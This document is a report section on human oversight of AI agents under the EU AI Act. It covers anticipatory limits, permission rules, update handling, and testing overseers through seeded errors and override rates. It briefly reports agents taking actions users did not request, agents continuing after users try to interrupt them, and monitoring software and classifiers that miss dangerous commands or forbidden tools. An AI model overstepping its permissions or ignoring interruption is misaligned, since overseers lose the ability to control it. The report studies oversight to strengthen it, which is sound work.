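### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight requirements in Article 14(4) depend on a form of control that is hard to establish over agents. The requirements can be met only if people can understand what the system is doing while it is doing it, and if it is technically possible to stop or undo its actions. Agents may act too fast for people to follow, especially if they pass work to other agents, and some of their actions are irreversible.

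Stop buttons and rollbacks also have weaknesses. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult when the agent meets new situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, includes agents that give back control only after acting and agents that continue after the user tries to interrupt them.

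The argument does not show that Article 14 is unworkable, although it is strong for an agent with wide powers. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If a provider cannot make a high-risk agent that people can stop in time, it should presumably narrow the agent's powers or not sell it for that use. For example, if an agent can draft benefit decisions but not send them, an officer still has a clear point at which to refuse them. Many agents are not high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to them and the deployer has to decide how much control it needs.

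### Setting limits before the agent runs

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. The person responsible for an agent would write down in advance its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. After the agent has acted, the responsible person would inspect what it did and revise the document. People would still step in while the agent is running, but mainly when one of the handover conditions is met.

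One example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It may have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a late request or a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A person approving the refusals one at a time would not notice this pattern.

A small council could apply the proposal to an agent that answers questions about benefits:

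- **Purpose:** answer routine questions and book appointments.
- **Limits:** read the claim file and draft letters, but never change a payment, close a claim or write to anyone except the claimant.
- **Values:** put people in urgent need ahead of questions that are quick to answer.
- **Handover:** pass the case to an officer if the claimant mentions eviction, disputes a decision or asks for something new.

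Suppose the document takes 20 hours to write, inspection takes two hours a week, and the council revises the document four times a year at five hours each. That comes to 144 hours, just under a tenth of a post. Adding 240 hours for re-testing brings the total to about a quarter of a post for one agent, not counting the time staff spend on cases the agent hands over.

The council would also need an agent that reliably follows the limits and logs that let an officer see patterns across hundreds of cases, neither of which it can produce itself. Baum and colleagues warn that the arrangement will fail if it relies on an unsupported person, and say the deployer should postpone using a high-risk agent if the technical conditions are not in place. Their account covers one person supervising agents and does not yet extend to an institution, such as a council, or to several people sharing the job.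 They also leave open whether writing such a document could count as a "substantial modification" that turns the deployer into a provider.

The closest experimental test had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group chose whether to approve each action. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The first group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, and the second blocked about 40%.

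The rules did little because 81% of them were "ask", which postponed the decision. People then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, though some of those actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Yan added later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups were not fully random. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody had a chance to inspect the results and revise the rules, which is central to the proposal. The experiment is therefore evidence against planning ahead quickly and without revision.

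Limits work better when they depend on how much damage an action can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, and examining more closely those that are new, expensive or affect other people. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with similar limits. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but must ask before submitting a computing job or writing to the user's other files, where they might change their own permissions.

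This can make approval manageable again. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, the overseer of an agent that takes 600 actions a day would have about five to approve, and could spend several minutes on each. The overseer of a benefits agent that sends letters would have more to approve. The remaining actions still need regular review for patterns like the refused students, but few people seem to do it. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did.

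The deployer should enforce the most important limits by withholding access. An agent without a login to the payment system cannot change a payment, whatever instructions it is given. Software that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden ones is less reliable. When Yan tested such a classifier with simulated "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have.

### Newer models and software that checks

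Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so an organisation that refuses every update can leave people exposed to errors the provider has already fixed. But fewer errors by the system do not always mean fewer errors in the final decisions. Suppose the old version makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, of a kind that overseers know well and catch 80% of the time, so six get through. The new version makes only 15, but ten are of an unfamiliar kind that overseers catch 20% of the time. Eight of those and one of the five familiar mistakes get through, for a total of nine.

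Before relying on a better model, a deployer has to know its error rate on the deployer's own cases, which kinds of error are new, and whether overseers recognise them. The provider's average score does not measure any of these.

Software can also help people oversee an agent, and in Anthropic's experiment it did far better than people did. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, but he agrees that constant requests for approval do not make people safe. Among the flagged sessions it examined, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

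A deployer needs to know what the checking software is designed to detect. A program that recognises a command to delete a database may be unable to detect that a benefit refusal was based on the wrong income. The deployer also needs to know who receives the warnings, how many harmless actions the software blocks, and whether an update can change it without notice, since the software needs re-testing too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

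### Choosing how to handle updates

| Option | Main drawback | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a version | Old errors remain, and the cases still change | The provider no longer fixes security faults in it |
| Update and re-test | Takes staff time at short notice | The last test report names an older version than the log |
| Limit what the system may do | Gives up part of the saving | Staff have widened its permissions to avoid requests |
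| Rely on the provider's monitoring | The provider cannot see the deployer's outcomes | Nobody can name a fault that the provider has reported |

Freezing the AI system at one version is useful for a few weeks while the organisation tests the next one. Freezing it permanently usually fails, because providers withdraw old versions and the organisation then has to accept several years of changes at once. Some online services do not let customers freeze a version, so the organisation should ask before signing a contract.

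Provider monitoring is a useful addition because a provider can notice a fault across many customers before any one of them does. But Anthropic says it has limited visibility into what customers build with its models and cannot see whether a person later reviews an agent's work. A provider with these limits cannot tell a hospital whether its overseers are keeping up with changes to the system.

For decisions that seriously affect people, re-testing is hard to replace. A small deployer that cannot afford to re-test after every update should first limit what the system can do, for example by letting it draft messages but not send them, because a limit enforced through access rights keeps working when the model changes. It can then use its testing hours for the updates that matter most. A manager can check whether testing is keeping up by asking an overseer which version they last saw tested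 and comparing it with the version in today's log.

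## Testing whether oversight catches errors

A deployer's records can show that a trained person approved every case without showing whether that person studied the output or just clicked a button. To find out whether oversight works, a manager, auditor or regulator needs evidence of what overseers do when the AI system is wrong.

### Checklists and performance tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test human oversight. In a checklist audit, an auditor asks whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but the answers show only that the organisation followed a procedure. In a performance test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while someone counts how many bad outputs they notice and correctly override. Performance tests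 need people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, the researcher Johann Laux described an employer who gives an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad. The employer can then say it has given instructions. To find out whether they work, it would have to test the overseer afterwards, which Laux admits is slow and costly.

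AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation therefore can't rely on another organisation's test result just because their systems have similar accuracy.

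Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a performance test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The office with the two sheets of paper would pass the checklist and never be tested. It seems better to choose which systems to test by how much harm a missed error could do.

The AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it after the event. A deployer can guard against this by writing down the test and the pass mark before it sees any results. In its *Human review* audit guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly asks organisations to document the sample size, target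 accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that overseers change or reject. It is easy to collect, since software can count overrides automatically, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. Suppose a benefits office reviews 9,000 flagged decisions a year and overrides 180 of them, a rate of 2%:

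| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | What 180 overrides could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | Overseers rejected at least 135 correct outputs |
| 2% | 180 | Overseers caught all the errors, none of them, or any number in between |
| 5% | 450 | Overseers missed at least 270 errors |

To estimate the error rate, a second officer can decide a random 300 of these cases without seeing the AI's output or the first officer's decision. At 12 minutes each, this takes 60 hours. If 15 of the AI's outputs turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 7.5%. The second officer will sometimes be wrong, so a third person should settle disagreements.

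A single override rate can also hide a group of people whose cases nobody reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports the regulator's 2026 findings on UK employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most said that their managers made the decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring ones. In its case study, a tool labels candidates green, amber or red, and the manager only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager makes the final click.

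Suppose such a tool labels 200 candidates green and 800 red, and the manager turns down 100 of the greens. The employer could report an override rate of 10% even if nobody reconsidered any of the reds. An auditor should therefore ask for separate override rates for favourable and unfavourable outputs.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that reviewers should check recommendations and not "routinely" apply them. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that a reviewer isn't checking, because a reviewer should usually agree with a very accurate system. It becomes suspicious if the reviewer cannot explain any of the decisions.

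Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, human involvement counts only if a person assesses every decision, so spot checks are not enough, according to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A UK council can still save money by reviewing only flagged cases, but if the other decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, it must treat them as solely automated and provide the safeguards the law requires.

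### Review times and appeals

Review times can show that some checks did not happen. If it takes four minutes to open an employer's record, an officer who approved a case in 40 seconds did not consult it. A long review time is weaker evidence that the officer checked the record, because the officer may have been on the phone. If managers set a minimum time, some staff will leave the file open until that time has passed.

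It is more useful to check whether overseers spend longer on difficult cases and open the records they need. But overseers can make a visible effort and still miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. So asking overseers how sure they are is not a substitute for testing them.

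A successful appeal can reveal an error that an overseer missed, but most such errors never reach an appeal. Suppose overseers let 180 wrong decisions through, half of which leave the claimant worse off. If one in ten of those 90 people appeals, the office learns of only nine of the 180 errors. People who received too much money have no reason to complain. Some claimants also win because they supply a new document, so their success shows little about the quality of the original review. An office can also reduce successful appeals by making it harder to appeal, even if overseers miss just as many errors.

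Appeals are still valuable because they show what kinds of mistake get through. The office can use those mistakes to build a better test.

### How seeded errors work

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real cases to see whether overseers notice it. Since the tester knows the right answer, the share that overseers catch directly measures their performance on those errors. In its audit guidance, the ICO lists a version of this, "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that human review is meaningful.

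If overseers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, the rate is the same, but the larger sample narrows the interval to about 53% to 67%.

Suppose the system errs in 5% of the 9,000 reviewed cases. At a 60% catch rate, overseers correct 270 of the 450 errors and let 180 through. If that rate is estimated from only 50 seeded errors, the number let through could plausibly be from about 120 to 240. With 200 seeded errors, the range is about 150 to 210.

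These intervals hold only if the seeds resemble the system's real mistakes and the overseers perform alike. If five overseers catch 90% and five catch 30%, the team also scores 60%, but half of the claimants get a much worse check. One person's score on 20 seeds has a margin of about 21 points either way, which is far too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

The test also needs correct outputs, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. If overseers wrongly reject 2% of the 8,550 correct outputs, they create 171 new errors while correcting 270. The office then ends up with 351 wrong decisions instead of 450, so errors fall by much less than the catch rate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from synergy, a more demanding aim in which people correct the bad outputs, leave the good ones alone, and ideally achieve more with the AI than either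 would alone.

Whether 60% is good enough depends on what the office would do otherwise. If officers working without the AI would get 6% of the same cases wrong, or 540 decisions, then 351 wrong decisions is an improvement. If they would get only 3% wrong, or 270, then the AI and its overseers are adding errors.

### Building a fair test

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to test scientific judgement using known errors. The tester first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then makes a single change, which makes it easier to tell what the reviewer missed. For a benefits case, the tester could take a closed file with a confirmed income and alter the AI's calculation so that it counts one month's wages twice.

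The procedure also compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit the material. The same comparison is useful for testing people. If overseers catch 60% of planted errors during ordinary work but 90% when told to look for mistakes, they have the skill but don't always use it.

Seeds should come mainly from mistakes the system has made. If they are too obvious, the overseers' score will be too high. Too many seeds can also distort the result, because overseers might look harder than usual when errors become much more common. If 9,000 cases already contain 450 errors, adding 200 seeds changes the work only modestly, but if they contain only 45, the same seeds make errors more than five times as common.

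Unfair outputs are harder to seed because a single case may look reasonable. The tester can create two applications that differ only in nationality, give one a worse score in the AI's recommendation, and send them to different overseers. Even then, Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so the deployer has to decide in advance which one it is testing.

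Some failures have to be tested with a drill rather than a planted error. To test whether an overseer can take over when the CT tool stops working, for example, the hospital could announce a practice outage, ask the radiologist on duty to switch to the manual procedure, and time the switch.

### Costs and safeguards

If each seed takes 40 minutes to prepare and check and an overseer takes 12 minutes to review it, 50 seeds take about 43 hours and cost €1,700 at €40 an hour. Two hundred seeds take 173 hours, almost a tenth of the 1,800 hours the office spends reviewing 9,000 cases, and cost €6,900. Quadrupling the number of seeds only halves the width of the confidence interval, so a small deployer may do better to run 50 and accept a rough answer. Councils with the same system can share seeds, provided each tests its own staff.

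A false case can do real harm if it escapes from the test. These precautions reduce the risk:

- Use invented people or anonymised closed cases, and never change the record of someone with a live claim.
- Keep a list of the seeds where overseers cannot see it, and have the payment or letter system block every case on that list.
- Have a named person on call who can step in if an overseer catches a seed and is about to contact a claimant, a doctor or the police.
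- Remove the seeds afterwards from statistics, case records and any data used to retrain the AI.
- Stop the test if it delays urgent work. A radiologist should not be reading a planted scan while a patient with a possible haemorrhage is waiting.

Staff should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. If managers use the first results to punish people, overseers will start looking for the test cases and warning each other about them. Overseers will probably cooperate more if they see their own results privately and managers see only the team's results.

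### What experiments with overseers have found

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well.

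The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group, of 460, had no AI. The second, of 474, saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third, of 477, saw recommendations from an AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, but the discriminatory one led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, because the professionals' own preferences still affected whom they chose.

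The overseers also often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A high override rate can be as misleading as a low one. A manager who saw nearly half of the recommendations overridden might conclude that these overseers were alert and independent, yet the discriminatory AI still shifted their decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low agreement to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. The experiment is clearly limited because participants earned only a few euros, judged strangers from short profiles, and had a financial reason to favour performance over fairness. It is still good evidence that professional experience and a warning do not reliably stop people from adopting a system's bias.

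In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they lacked feedback on whether decisions were right and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases. Deliberately planted errors can provide some of that feedback within days, while the outcome of a loan may take years to become known.

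Other experiments also found that people's decisions can move towards a system's mistakes:

- At the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates for interview after seeing neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.
- In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.
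- In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience, according to the EDPS.

None of these experiments gives a catch rate that a hospital or council could use as its own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses controlled and largely artificial tasks, and that studies of how people oversee AI at work are only beginning. People may be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

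### Relying on oversight without testing it

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 38 people working in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden who develop, use or study AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. FRA reports in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that interviewees relied strongly on human oversight as a general safeguard. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen their safeguards, how well these worked, or whether anyone had tested them.

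None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Their safeguards included training, manual review of doubtful results, and telling staff that the final responsibility was theirs. Telling caseworkers this makes clear who will be blamed for an error, but it does not help them notice a wrong income figure.

The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the high-risk duties applied, and the FRA says they are not representative. They show that some organisations rely on untested oversight in sensitive areas, but not how common this is.

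### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Critics see a more basic problem than missing tests. Ben Green's 2021 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which Langer and colleagues cite, argues that people often cannot do what oversight rules expect of them. It argues that the rules then make a flawed system look acceptable and let the agency that bought it avoid responsibility.

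Laux also points out that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a person is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the person cannot catch the system's errors. He describes the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the first reaction was to blame the pilots, but it later emerged that an automated system had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

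Expert groups can do little without power, as England's 2020 exam grades show. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied, so its existence could reassure the public without protecting any student.

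Defenders of oversight can answer that weak oversight caused these failures. In the benefits example, dismissing the overseers would leave 450 wrong decisions instead of 351. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, identifies two further arguments in the literature: oversight can reduce bias and error, and it creates accountability by assigning the task to a person. The accountability argument is close to what the critics object to, since the named person may have had no power to prevent the harm.

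The critics are right about untested oversight, because a deployer that has never measured how many errors its overseers catch has no basis for saying that they make the system safe. The case for oversight is stronger where overseers have time, authority and a measured catch rate. Even then, if a system discriminates by design, correcting individual outputs leaves the cause in place, and the deployer should fix or withdraw the system. The FRA (2025) calls oversight "not a blanket solution" and wants other safeguards alongside it.

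Testing can also make it harder to blame staff unfairly. If managers know that a team catches only 60% of errors under its normal caseload, they can't plausibly treat each missed error as one officer's negligence. But testing helps only if a bad result has consequences. The deployer should decide in advance what score will lead it to restrict or stop the system, and who will give the order.

### Finding the cause of missed errors

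A catch rate does not explain why overseers missed the rest. Suppose the benefits office's overseers missed 80 of 200 seeds. The tester can return those cases some weeks later, mixed with correct ones, and change one condition at a time:

| Result when overseers try again | Number of seeds | Likely barrier | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| They catch the error when they have no time limit | 35 | Too little time | Caseload, staffing or the share of cases reviewed |
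| They catch it once the tester attaches an employer's record | 20 | Missing records | Access to the other office's system |
| They still miss a kind of error that arrived with the last update | 15 | An outdated brief | The overseers' instructions and test cases |
| They still miss a kind of error that their course covered | 10 | Weak training | The course, with practice on real failures |

The categories overlap: an officer who would have needed ten minutes to fetch a record lacked both the record and the time. Some overseers will also remember a case or guess that it is a test, so the tester should ask them what they noticed when they first reviewed it. If several saw the error but approved the case anyway, they may lack the authority to reject it, which none of the four changes would fix.

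The investigation also depends on logs that show what was on the overseer's screen. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later that intervention had still been possible. Royce Priem replies that nobody can reconstruct this unless the system recorded it at the time. If the log shows only "approved", the office cannot tell whether the overseer misread a warning or never received it.

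After making a change, the office needs to test again with new seeds. With 200 seeds in each round, a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% is only just larger than chance would easily explain. With 50 seeds in each round, the same rise could well be luck, so the office should run another round before it cuts staff or sends overseers more cases.
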